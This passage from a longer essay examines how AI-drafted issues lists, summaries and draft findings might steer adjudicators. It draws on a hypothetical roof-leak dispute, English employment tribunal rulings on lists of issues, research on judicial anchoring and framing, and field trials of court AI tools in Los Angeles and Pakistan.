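Suppose, using invented numbers, that the adjudicator's support for "poor work caused the leak" is 6 and the support for "a storm caused it" is 4. The judged probability of poor work is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60, and the homeowner wins the point. Then suppose the list instead describes the storm as "wind lifted the tiles, hail cracked them, or driving rain got in beneath them". The longer description may bring to mind possibilities that the adjudicator hadn't considered. If it raises the support for the storm to 7, the probability of poor work falls to 6 ÷ 13, or 0.46, and the homeowner loses £6,000 because of a small change in wording.

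The number of separate entries can have a similar effect. People who know little about a question tend to start by treating the listed possibilities as equally likely, which is known as partition dependence. If the list gave a storm and poor work as the two possible causes, poor work would start with a probability of one half. If wind, hail and driving rain were listed separately instead of as a storm, that would fall to one quarter. Good evidence should reduce this effect, because the adjudicator then has more to go on than the layout of the list.

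The best legal evidence on the effect of detail comes from *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002), which reported six studies on civil wrongs, child custody and antitrust. Lawyers gave a higher probability to possibilities described in greater detail, so legal training evidently doesn't remove the effect. But forecasting how a case will end is a different task from deciding what happened, and a judge who has heard the evidence may rely less on the wording of a list.

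More detail can even make people break a basic rule of probability. In an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Irvine recounts, lay people thought a fictional woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Similarly, "the roofer left a gap around the chimney and rain came through it" may sound more convincing than "poor work caused the leak", although it describes only one way poor work could have caused the leak.

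A language model could easily produce this kind of imbalance without stating anything false. If the homeowner's lawyer has described the gap over two pages and the roofer has written only "it was the storm", a faithful summary will have more detail on the homeowner's side. Adding possible forms of storm damage to balance the summary would create a different problem, because the roofer did not raise them.

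### Evidence in the order of events or by issue

An issues list also affects the order in which the adjudicator reads the evidence. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, psychologists who studied mock jurors in the 1980s, proposed that jurors build a story from the evidence and then choose the verdict that best fits that story. In their experiments, mock jurors were more likely to side with a party whose evidence followed the order of events, particularly when the other side's was arranged by witness and so jumped back and forth in time.

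Arranging evidence by issue breaks up a story in much the same way. Suppose the roofer finished on Monday, rain came in on Thursday, the homeowner complained that evening, and the roofer sent the text about £15,000 on Friday morning. In that order, the text looks like an attempt to make up for bad work. In a bundle arranged by issue, the text appears under price, the complaint under quality of work and the rain under causation. An adjudicator could read all three sections carefully and never ask why the roofer offered a discount the morning after the leak.

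The story may be misleading. The roofer might have offered the discount to get paid quickly, and an arrangement by issue could protect the roofer from an inference based only on timing. It would also make the adjudicator look for direct evidence of poor work.

Some research suggests that following the order of events helps people understand a case. KAKEN's *1995 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1995), from Japan's database of publicly funded research, describes experiments on groups that made decisions such as verdicts. Some members had mentally organised the evidence as a timeline, and others around the witnesses. The majority type tended to dominate the discussion. Members generally understood the evidence better in groups with a timeline majority, while a witness-centred majority hindered their understanding. The report doesn't describe any effect on who won.

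Trial structure more generally seems to affect verdicts. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and listed trial structure among the factors with consistent effects, along with the definitions of legal terms and the verdicts available. Like the experiments by Pennington and Hastie, these studies concern jurors. A judge who has read hundreds of files by issue may find it easier to put the events back in order than a juror would.

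The American Arbitration Association's tool produces a timeline as well as a list of key issues, which could help the arbitrator see the connection between the leak and the text message. But the timeline also depends on which events are included. If it included the text message but left out a storm warning from Wednesday, every entry could be correct and the timeline would still favour the homeowner.

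## How far does a list of issues bind the hearing?

An adjudicator can usually correct a bad list of issues at the hearing, but by then both sides have prepared their cases around it, and the correction may come too late to help much. English employment tribunals are a good example, because appeal judges have often had to rule on how closely a tribunal must follow its list.

### How a list shapes a case

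Disclosure covers documents relevant to the issues, so the list affects what each side looks for. If the list in the roof case left out the price, the roofer would have little reason to search old text messages.

The list also affects how much time each point gets. In *Dr L Tarn v Dr N Hughes and Others*, an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, a family doctor's agreed list covered 30 separate acts. The employment tribunal had set aside six days for the hearing, which works out at five acts a day.

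In October 2025, the London South region was setting dates in early 2029 for hearings of more than ten days, according to the Employment Tribunals (England & Wales) *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025). When a claimant there makes many allegations, the judge and the parties discuss whether the first hearing should cover only some of them. An AI tool that split one complaint into several issues could therefore lengthen both the hearing and the wait for it.

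Working too long on the details can also delay the hearing. In *E Kamphues v Venator Materials UK Ltd*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal judge thought there was much to be said for setting an early hearing date. Repeated attempts to get a clearer account of the claim had only pushed the hearing further away.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises employers to push early for an agreed list of issues to narrow the case. It gives this advice partly because claimants are using AI, which employment judges said in March 2026 was contributing to more complex pleadings and expanded claims.

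After the hearing, a party can use the list to check the decision. In *AMS vs Scot Group Limited* (Employment Tribunal, 2026), a claimant asked the tribunal to reconsider whether it had dealt with every issue on the final list.

### Parekh and the missing question

The London Borough of Brent dismissed Shailesh Parekh, a school bursar, in 2009, giving his capability as the reason. Parekh had no lawyer at the preliminary hearing, where the employment judge "definitively recorded" three issues, all about whether the council had acted reasonably. One was whether it had reasonably treated capability as a sufficient reason to dismiss him. That wording assumed that capability was the real reason, which Parekh had never conceded and the council had to prove.

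Parekh appealed on the ground that the list prevented him from disputing the reason. The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that it did, but thought the judge had been entitled to restrict the case in this way. In *Parekh v London Borough of Brent* (2012), Lord Justice Mummery held in the Court of Appeal that the list had no such effect, because it recorded a discussion and was neither an order nor a ruling on any disputed point. The appeal failed, but Parekh could still challenge the reason and had never needed permission to do so.

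Mummery added that an agreed list will generally limit the hearing to the issues on it. But a tribunal need not "stick slavishly" to the list if that would impair its duty to decide the case on the law and the evidence. A party who thinks the list is wrong should ask the tribunal to reconsider it rather than appeal.

By then the case had made no progress for almost two years, and the two sides' estimated costs in the Court of Appeal alone were about £36,000. The list never had the force that Parekh feared, but an appeal judge had read it as though it did.

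Adkinson (2011) describes an earlier example of the problem, an appeal in which the judges attached the parties' agreed list to their judgment as "a useful illustration of how not to do the exercise". They warned employment judges not to accept such lists uncritically.

### Mervyn and the question nobody answered

In Marion Mervyn's case, nobody corrected the list of issues before the tribunal reached its decision. Mervyn, an office administrator without a lawyer, walked out of work in November 2016 after what she described as humiliating treatment by the managing director. She claimed unfair dismissal, "including constructive dismissal". In a constructive dismissal, an employee resigns because of the employer's serious breach of contract, and the law treats the resignation as a dismissal. But Mervyn also insisted that she had not resigned. One of the appeal judges later said that a person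 with no legal training might well think it unwise to admit resigning.

At a telephone hearing, the employment judge took Mervyn's statement at face value and set the issue as whether her employer had dismissed her. The judge wrote in the order that her claim had to fail if she had resigned, so the tribunal would not need evidence about the director's alleged misbehaviour. The director then cited the order in a witness statement as a reason for not answering her allegations in detail.

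Both sides confirmed the issues at the start of the final hearing. The tribunal found that Mervyn had resigned, said it struggled to explain why, and dismissed the claim without deciding the reason.

In *Mervyn v BW Controls Ltd* (2020), Lord Justice Bean held in the Court of Appeal that the real issue was why Mervyn had resigned. A claim of constructive dismissal "shouted out" from her pleadings, and the employer had even suggested a suitable question before the telephone hearing. Asking the parties to confirm the old list of issues was not enough when one of them had no lawyer. The employer had eight witnesses available, so adding the issue would have delayed the hearing by half a day at most. Instead, the claim went back to a tribunal more than three years after Mervyn had left.

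### Moustache and the claim nobody made

Nicole Moustache, a hospital administrator, also represented herself. Her first claim alleged discrimination because of her age and a physical disability. The hospital trust later dismissed her after 13 months of sick leave, and she filed a second claim, for unfair dismissal, without ticking the box for discrimination. The trust's solicitors drafted a list covering both claims, which she accepted by email.

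In *Moustache v Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2025), the claimant argued after losing that the employment tribunal should also have considered whether her dismissal was discrimination because of her mental ill health. The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed, pointing to references to stress and anxiety in her claim form and witness statement. The Court of Appeal restored the original decision. Lord Justice Warby held that the agreed list of issues already covered every claim in her pleadings. To consider another, the tribunal would have had to prompt her to make it, which would have breached its duty of impartiality.

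Warby also held that a tribunal should identify the issues from an objective reading of the pleadings and will usually be wrong to look for them in later documents such as witness statements. An AI tool that searches the whole hearing bundle could make this mistake by treating a witness's passing remark as an issue.

### When a tribunal should depart from the list

The judgments lead to roughly these rules for English employment tribunals:

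| Situation | What the tribunal should do |
|---|---|
| The list leaves out a claim that a party has pleaded and not abandoned | Decide the claim, amending the list if necessary |
| A party has abandoned a pleaded claim | Leave it undecided |
| Nobody has pleaded the claim | Leave it out, unless basic fairness makes it essential to raise it |
| Lawyers on both sides agreed the list, and one side later relies on a point outside it | Normally keep to the list |

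Under Bean's judgment in *Mervyn*, timing is important when a tribunal considers amending a list of issues. Changing the list before anyone gives evidence is very different from departing from it in the final decision. The tribunal should also consider whether lawyers agreed the list and whether a change would disrupt the hearing.

Lists limit defences too, as the barristers' chambers Littleton Chambers (2020) notes in discussing *Scicluna v Zippy Stitch*, a 2018 Court of Appeal decision. The tribunal found that a company had agreed to pay a salary. On appeal, the company complained that the tribunal had not considered whether the company could afford to pay. The complaint failed because both sides' lawyers had agreed a list without that issue.

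People without lawyers can expect more help from the tribunal. They appear in about one case in three, according to 2023 government figures that the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper cites in *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*. When either side has no lawyer, it is good practice for the tribunal to check at the start whether the list reflects the real dispute. The tribunal should also make allowances for a claim form written by a lay person.

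But the tribunal does not have to look for a better claim than the one the person has made. In *Shane Maltby v Chestnut Inns Limited*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied *Moustache* to the case of a chef who had no lawyer, and held that the employment tribunal had made no error by not asking whether he was relying on a further disability.

The right amount of help depends partly on how well the person seems to understand the case. Warby gave weight to Moustache's evident skill with words, but a language model can now supply that skill. The Law Gazette reported on a claimant who had used ChatGPT to write her statement and submissions. The documents appeared to address the issues, but her oral arguments were vague, and the judge had a strong feeling that she didn't understand her own claim. If someone like her accepted a list by email, a tribunal might trust that agreement too much.

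When parties agree a list, they are also asking the tribunal to run the case in a certain way. If an AI tool writes a list for the judge alone, the parties have not agreed to it, and it would be hard to argue that they have given up a point missing from it. The same is true in India, where the court frames the issues itself. ICC arbitrators now tend to avoid detailed early lists, so they run less risk of holding parties to an incomplete one.

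### Two opposite legal errors

A tribunal makes a legal error if it fails to decide a claim that a party has raised and not abandoned, or if it decides a point that the parties had no fair chance to argue.

Human judges miss claims even when they don't use AI. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *Manuel v Netduma Ltd* (2026), the claim form expressly referred to a claim that the employer had mistreated the claimant for raising a health and safety concern, but the employment judge wrongly treated this as a new claim. According to Employment Cases Update, the tribunal in *Jeffcoat v Hudson Business Centres Ltd* (2026) made a similar mistake when it required the claimant to amend the pleadings, although the existing wording already supported the discrimination claim.

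A tribunal has to answer only enough of the questions on the list to decide each claim. In the roof case, an adjudicator who finds that the parties never agreed on £15,000 can leave issue 2 undecided.

Deciding a point that nobody argued can be just as serious. In one disability discrimination case, an employment judge raised a time limit mid-hearing, although the employer had never relied on it. The claimant had too little opportunity to respond, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the whole case to a different tribunal. Employment Cases Update's *Matovu v The Chambers of Mr Martin Porter KC & Ors* (2026) summarises a successful appeal over two requests to amend a claim. The judge had made one request subject to conditions that the other side never asked for, and had rejected the other request on grounds that nobody had argued.

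In a 2025 appeal by a claimant called Mallik, the Employment Appeal Tribunal set aside a decision to strike out part of her claim because the employment tribunal had not given her a reasonable opportunity to address the relevant matters. It rejected her separate complaint that the employment tribunal had left an issue off the list for the final hearing.

### How an AI tool could cause either error

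The roof dispute would go to an ordinary civil court, so the employment cases are only a guide. Suppose the court's AI tool misses the text message and leaves issues 1 and 2 off its list. Neither side looks for other messages about the price, and nobody asks the roofer about the text at the hearing. The adjudicator finds the work sound and awards £18,000.

The homeowner pleaded the price cut, so the adjudicator should have decided whether there was one. A homeowner who had accepted the list without a lawyer could make an argument similar to Mervyn's. If the homeowner's lawyer had agreed to the list, a court might hold the homeowner to it, as in *Scicluna*. If the message appeared only in the bundle and the defence never mentioned a price cut, *Moustache* suggests that the adjudicator made no error. In any of these situations, an appeal could easily cost more than the £3,000 at stake.

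Suppose the tool adds the question "Did the roofer finish the work by the agreed date?", although neither side has mentioned a date. Both sides can object if they see the list before the hearing. If neither objects, the issue may become part of the pleadings. In the Employment Tribunal's *Mr Dujon Lecointe v Hyperoptic Ltd* (2025), the judge amended a claimant's pleadings to add two disability claims "in the form set out in the List of Issues".

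The other side may object to a new point that first appears in a list. In *The principles relevant to amendment applications*, Laxton describes an employer that highlighted the new assertions in a draft list and argued that the claimant needed permission to add them.

It would be worse if the question about the date first appeared in the tool's draft findings, after the hearing. An adjudicator who adopted the draft and deducted £1,000 for lateness would decide a point that neither side had argued. The roofer might have had a good answer, such as a message from the homeowner asking for a later start.

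A tool with a good knowledge of law could cause the same error. Suppose the roofer had denied agreeing to a lower price but had never argued that such an agreement would not be binding. The tool might add issue 2 anyway. If the adjudicator then decided that issue for the roofer without raising it with the parties, the homeowner would lose £3,000 without a chance to show that they had given something in return for the lower price, such as dropping a complaint.

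Parties can raise such objections in time only if they know how the tool was used. In *Evans v HMRC*, a tax case, the judge used AI for summaries rather than a list of issues and disclosed this in the decision. The judge, who had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest, wrote that the judgment applied "has been entirely mine". In *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, McGurk expects questions about when a tribunal must give notice of how it has used AI. If AI produced a list of issues, notice in the final decision would come too late for the parties to correct the list or gather evidence on a missing issue.

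## Do people who decide cases follow what is proposed to them?

The harm from a faulty list or draft depends partly on how readily adjudicators accept it. How often they agree with a tool doesn't show how much it influenced them. If an adjudicator adopts a draft finding that a roofer's work was poor, the draft may have swayed them, or a surveyor's report may have led them to the same conclusion without it.

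Asking the adjudicator is not much better. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, admits to not being able to pinpoint every small choice behind a ruling, because a clerk's first thoughts blend into the memo and then into the judge's own work. Researchers therefore give similar cases to different groups, vary what is proposed to each group, and compare the decisions.

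### Numbers that judges should ignore

Judges have trouble ignoring a number, even when they know it is meaningless. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, gave experienced legal professionals a demand for a particular sentence and asked what sentence they would impose. In one study the demand came from an irrelevant source, in another participants knew the number was random, and in a third they produced it themselves by throwing dice. Their sentences moved towards the demand in all three studies.

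A proposed sentence can have a large effect on the sentence a judge gives. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months for the same crime. That is about 36% of the 22-month difference between the demands.

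If an AI draft had the same influence in the roof case, a drafted repair cost of £6,000 instead of £3,500 would raise the award by about £900. The effect could be smaller, because a surveyor's estimate would give the adjudicator a better starting figure. It could also be larger, because an adjudicator has more reason to trust a draft based on the case papers than a demand from a student.

American researchers found similar effects in civil cases and summarise their work on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. They gave federal judges a serious personal injury case. Some of the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss it for not meeting the $75,000 threshold for that type of claim in federal court. The motion was frivolous, but the judges who ruled on it awarded 29% less than the others. In another experiment, settlement offers affected judges' awards even though the researchers had reminded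 them that settlement talks are inadmissible. Legal caps on damages influenced the awards of American, Canadian and Dutch judges.

Even an absurd number can affect a person's judgment. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie give the example of asking whether the average law review article has more or fewer than 11,432,839 words, which is apt to influence the reader's estimate of the length. An adjudicator who notices that £6,000 has become £60,000 in a draft might therefore correct the mistake and still settle on too high a figure.

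Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical cases, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also cites signs of anchoring in real court records. The experiments all concern amounts of money or prison time, so they are weaker evidence about yes-or-no findings, such as whether poor work caused a leak.

### Gains and losses

*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 US magistrate judges for five common errors of judgement, including anchoring and framing. All five significantly affected the judges' decisions, although the judges seemed somewhat less prone to framing than lay people.

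Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018), in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, describe the framing test. The judges read about a copyright dispute on the eve of trial. The plaintiff was claiming $200,000 and had a 50% chance of winning, and each side would probably spend $50,000 on lawyers if the case went to trial. Half the judges advised the plaintiff on an offer from the defendant, and the other half advised the defendant on an offer from the plaintiff:

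| | Judges advising the plaintiff | Judges advising the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement offer | Receive $60,000 | Pay $140,000 |
| Average result of a trial, after lawyers' fees | Gain $50,000 | Lose $150,000 |
| Benefit of settling | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Settling was worth $10,000 to either party, but the judges favoured it more for the plaintiff, who stood to gain money, than for the defendant, who stood to lose it. This fits a well-known tendency to gamble to avoid a certain loss. The difference was smaller than among other people given similar problems.

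Lay people can be very sensitive to how a choice is worded. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. 72% chose the safe programme when told that 200 people would be saved, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

The copyright test is less direct evidence about wording, because the two groups of judges advised different parties. A later test gave its two groups much more similar facts. Thirty-eight administrative law judges in New York City assessed a rent system in which paying by credit card cost $50 more than paying cash. Of those who read about a $50 surcharge for using a card, 47% thought the system unfair, compared with 5% of those who read about a $50 discount for cash. The gap is striking, but the sample was very small. If the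 two groups were equal in size, nine judges in the first and one in the second thought the system unfair.

Rachlinski and Wistrich ran eight more experiments with a total of 1,186 judges, mostly from American state trial courts. The hypothetical cases included a salary dispute, a breach of contract, medical malpractice and a claim to water rights. The judges again treated losses differently from equivalent gains, this time when deciding legal questions.

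The effect may be smaller in court. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that reviews of many framing studies find a small to moderate effect on average, and that some research finds less loss aversion among experts. Some experiments also find that people acting on behalf of others don't overvalue what they already hold, and judges make decisions about other people's money. Some critics think loss aversion itself is overstated.

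A draft in the roof case could describe the disputed £3,000 as a discount the homeowner would lose or as extra money the roofer would gain. These experiments suggest that the choice could influence a judge. They did not test the effects of splitting or reordering issues.

### Recommendations that judges can reject

Courts have used a simpler kind of machine advice for years. Risk assessment tools estimate how likely an arrested or convicted person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Most use a fixed formula based on facts such as age and criminal record, and the judge is free to disagree.

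Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial release decisions and sentences. In a laboratory study they cite, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but the rates of wrong decisions did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool. Much of that agreement would probably have occurred anyway.

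Judges also reject advice selectively. In Virginia, judges were more likely to depart from the tool's recommendation for some groups than for others, and those departures meant longer sentences for Black defendants. The recommendations' influence there declined over time. Another study, of 62 judges, found that a minority made better decisions than the tool, apparently because they picked out relevant facts that it didn't have. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did little to predict misconduct.

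A throw of the dice can change a sentence while a serious estimate of risk barely affects a judge, possibly because the tasks differ. A sentence in months can shift slightly in response to any number, whereas a decision to release someone changes only if the advice is strong enough to reverse it. Judges who decide on release every day also have firm habits. An adjudicator could reject a draft finding about the roof, just as a judge can reject a risk score, but the draft would also come with reasons and with wording that the adjudicator could sign.

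The field trial may have understated the influence of the advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part and saw the risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone alike might ignore a score that is missing half the time but come to rely on one that appears in every case. Seeing the tool make mistakes could instead make the judge rely on it less. Raji and Liu support this with a mathematical model and simulations, not new observations of judges, so the concern is plausible but unconfirmed. A court testing a drafting tool can reduce the problem by giving some judges the tool in all their cases and others in none.

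### The Los Angeles trial of draft findings

The Los Angeles tool for checking debt claims is much more like the drafting tools that courts have begun to use. It helps staff decide whether a company that has bought an unpaid debt should get a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who hasn't answered the claim. Defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases in that court. The court's attorneys review as many as 30,000 requests a year and have about four minutes for each.

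Worledge and colleagues first checked 188 claims that the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements the researchers checked, although six had a serious defect. The court was already accepting much of what claimants proposed, with little time and nobody on the other side.

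The tool covers seven legal requirements, most of which it breaks into smaller questions. For each question it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and quotations linked to their pages in the file. For example, if the question is whether the company gave the date of the last payment, the tool quotes the sentence with the date. The reviewer then makes the decision.

For the trial, 66 law students attended an 80-minute training session and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A random draw determined who saw the tool's recommendations. The researchers compared the students' decisions with the majority view of three trained annotators.

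Students with the tool were right more often by 5.3 percentage points on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%. They also took 12.8 seconds less, a saving of 25.9%. Their confidence rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance. These are the shares of correct decisions on each requirement:

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
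| Balance owed | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Debtor's address | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sworn declaration | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Request matches the original claim | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Students with the tool did at least as well as the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests they were checking its advice. The differences from the tool alone were small and not statistically significant. On the remaining requirement, the students lost some of the tool's benefit by rejecting correct advice.

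### Which errors the tool prevented

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake here. Missing a defect harms the debtor, who may have to pay a claim that should have failed. Seeing a defect where there is none harms the company. The precision and recall scores in the study make it possible to work out roughly how many mistakes of each kind the students made in the 204 reviews per group. The table leaves out the two requirements on which no case had a defect:

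| Requirement | Reviews with a real defect | Defects missed: alone / with tool | False alarms: alone / with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 3 / 1 | 42 / 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 / 7 | 25 / 9 |
| Request matches claim | 18 | 7 / 1 | 13 / 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 3 / 2 | 26 / 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 / 3 | 22 / 11 |
| Total | 89 | 22 / 14 | 128 / 70 |

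Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which benefits the companies and saves the court from sending sound claims back. Debtors also gained, because the students missed 14 defects instead of 22. But about three quarters of that gain came from one requirement, whether the company was asking for more than it had originally claimed.

On the address requirement, students' overall accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.92, but the share of defects they caught fell from 0.68 to 0.63. The fall amounts to a single review, so it could easily be chance. It illustrates how overall accuracy can improve while one side becomes slightly worse off, which a court that looked only at accuracy would not notice.

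The trial also found some automation bias. Students who used the tool caught most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted a few that students without it had avoided. These losses were smaller than the gains from accepting correct advice. The links to quotations may have helped, since a student could check a date in seconds, but the trial did not test a version of the tool without links.

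### Why the trial doesn't test an issues list

Both groups worked from the same checklist of requirements, which the researchers and the court had drawn up from the law. The tool proposed answers but did not choose the questions. In the roof case, the equivalent would be to give every adjudicator the correct list of five issues and give half of the adjudicators a draft answer to each issue. That test could detect an adjudicator who accepts a wrong answer on the text message, but not one who never considers whether a price cut was binding because the tool left out issue 2.

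Worledge and colleagues point out that the checklist may also have raised accuracy in both groups, because the court's standard procedure doesn't include one. The comparison between the groups is still fair, but the baseline accuracy may be higher than it would be under the standard procedure.

The requirements are also much simpler than most disputed issues. A reviewer can find a date or an address on the page, but deciding whether a roofer's work was good enough means weighing evidence from both sides. The debtors hadn't answered, so the files contained no opposing account that the tool could have understated.

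The results may differ with court staff, who know the work better than students but have a time limit less than half as long for each case. The students without the tool averaged about 49 seconds on each requirement, or nearly six minutes a case, so most probably had time to finish. Reviewers with four minutes might rely on the tool more. They might also change their habits after months of mostly correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which should provide better evidence on both points.

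### Summaries and highlighting

A tool can also guide a reader without recommending an answer. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of doing this with 206 law students. The students had to find particular text in legal complaints (the documents that start an American lawsuit) and judge how good the complaints were. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting in the complaint itself, some saw both, and some saw neither.

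Highlighting cut task time by 30% with no loss of quality on the researchers' measures. The summaries made no difference to speed or quality. Students with both were faster than those with neither, but slower than those with highlighting alone, perhaps because they spent time reading a summary that didn't help them.

The result doesn't show that summaries are harmless. A one-sentence summary leaves little room to steer anyone, and students who had to find text in a complaint couldn't rely on the summary alone. An adjudicator with a three-page summary and a 600-page bundle might read only the summary. Two of the four researchers worked at Thomson Reuters, whose AI model the study used. Newer models write much better summaries.

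An advantage of highlighting is that the reader still sees the original words in context. In the roof case, an adjudicator who followed a highlight to "let me think about 15" would also see the roofer's next message. But highlighting also directs the reader's attention. A tool that marked every passage about the price and none about whether the agreement was binding could make issue 2 easier to overlook, and a task based on finding text might not reveal that.

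### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan's judiciary has tested an AI tool on working judges. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Average logins, compared with no access | Average prompts, compared with no access |
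|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT, with training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 more | 212 more |
| JudgeGPT, with a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 more | 25 more |
| The general course only | 182 | – | – |

Judges used the tool far more if they had learned how to apply it to their own work. The most widely quoted estimate is that courts in a district with the median share of trained judges, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than they would have if no judges had been trained, or 6.3% of the average for a district.

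Mehmood and colleagues produced this figure by comparing districts according to the share of judges who had received the tool and training in March 2024. They didn't compare the three groups directly because the court records count cases by district, not by judge, and the available records ended in December 2024, before the other two groups had started their courses. Judges volunteered for the programme, so a district with a high share may have had more judges who were keen to change how they worked. The researchers found no important differences between districts beforehand, which makes this explanation for the figure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

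The size of the effect is also surprising. If 20% of a district's judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, those judges resolved nearly a third more cases. But trained judges sent about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, while the average judge in the study was deciding about 115 cases a month. It is hard to see how so few prompts could speed up a whole caseload by that much, even if one good answer could save hours on a difficult judgment.

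### What the judges asked for

The chat records are more relevant than the number of resolved cases to whether the tool steers judges. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing, editing or formatting the text. In another fifth, judges asked the tool to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an order without much input from them. At the average rate of use, each trained judge would have made roughly 40 requests of this last kind.

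Training seems to have encouraged safer habits. Trained judges used the tool more for improving text and summarising, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. They were also more likely to decide first and then ask the tool to carry out the decision.

The trial provides little evidence on whether judges accepted the outcomes JudgeGPT suggested. The tool also responded to questions the judges chose to ask, whereas an issues list may arrive before a judge has read the file. For example, a judge who asks whether a promise to accept less money is binding has already identified issue 2.

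Mehmood and colleagues checked whether the quality of judgments had suffered. A language model compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the experiment began. It preferred the later judgment about 59% of the time for trained judges, compared with 42% in the group without JudgeGPT. The comparison covered only 259 judges, and the difference may be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's preference about 71% of the time, which was close to how often they agreed with each other. The model assessed only the text of the judgments, so a clear and well-reasoned judgment could score well even if it had missed an issue that one party raised.

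### Why appeals can miss steering

Appeals didn't rise either. Parties filed about 19 for every 1,000 resolved cases, and the estimated rate was less than 1% lower in districts with the median share of trained judges. This is some evidence that the tool didn't lead to many careless decisions, but much weaker evidence that it left outcomes unchanged.

The figures cover only appeals heard by other judges within the district courts. Appeals to the higher courts take years, so it was too early to see how often those courts would reverse decisions. The records also stopped nine months after the first judges began their training.

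Even complete records would miss many cases of steering. Parties appeal when they find a mistake, but a list or draft can influence a decision without introducing a mistake. Suppose the evidence on the cause of the leak is evenly balanced, and the wording of a draft leads the adjudicator to find for the roofer. The homeowner loses £6,000, but a reasonable adjudicator could have made the same finding, so an appeal would probably fail and a lawyer might advise against it.

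Steering could also leave the number of appeals unchanged if it only changed who lost. If a tool caused homeowners to lose 50 cases against roofers that they would otherwise have won, the number of disappointed parties would be the same. Better-written judgments might even discourage appeals by making a doubtful result look well founded. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to compare who won and how much they received, as well as how many people appealed.

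### How to test an issues list

None of the experiments described above gave adjudicators an AI-written issues list or a complete draft ruling and measured the effect on who won. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also leave document drafting out of their review.

An experiment could use the roof case and give all the adjudicators the same pleadings and evidence. One group would get a list with separate questions about whether the work was poor and whether it caused the leak. A second would get a list that merged those questions, and a third would get no list, to show what adjudicators decide when they work out the issues themselves. Any reliable difference in the awards would then come from the lists.

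A second experiment could test automation bias by leaving issue 2 off the list and counting how many adjudicators put it back. The file would have to be long enough that reading it independently takes substantial time. Nearly everyone would read all of a five-page file, so the result would be weak evidence of how a judge would act with hundreds of pages to read and a hearing the next morning.

Such a study would need many adjudicators. Suppose the homeowner wins the leak dispute 50% of the time with one list and 60% with the other. Researchers would need about 385 adjudicators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. For a difference of 20 points, they would need about 90 in each group. A study the size of *Inside the Judicial Mind*, divided into two groups, could miss an effect that changed the result in one case in ten. But Rachlinski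 and Wistrich recruited 1,186 judges at training events, and the Pakistani trial enrolled even more, so an experiment this large is feasible.

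## Is a machine's draft different from a law clerk's?

Supporters of AI drafting tools often point to law clerks when critics worry that a draft will steer the judge. Judges have worked from other people's drafts for more than a century, and the law still treats the decision as the judge's own. Opponents reply that a clerk is a person the judge knows, supervises and can replace.

### The case for an AI clerk

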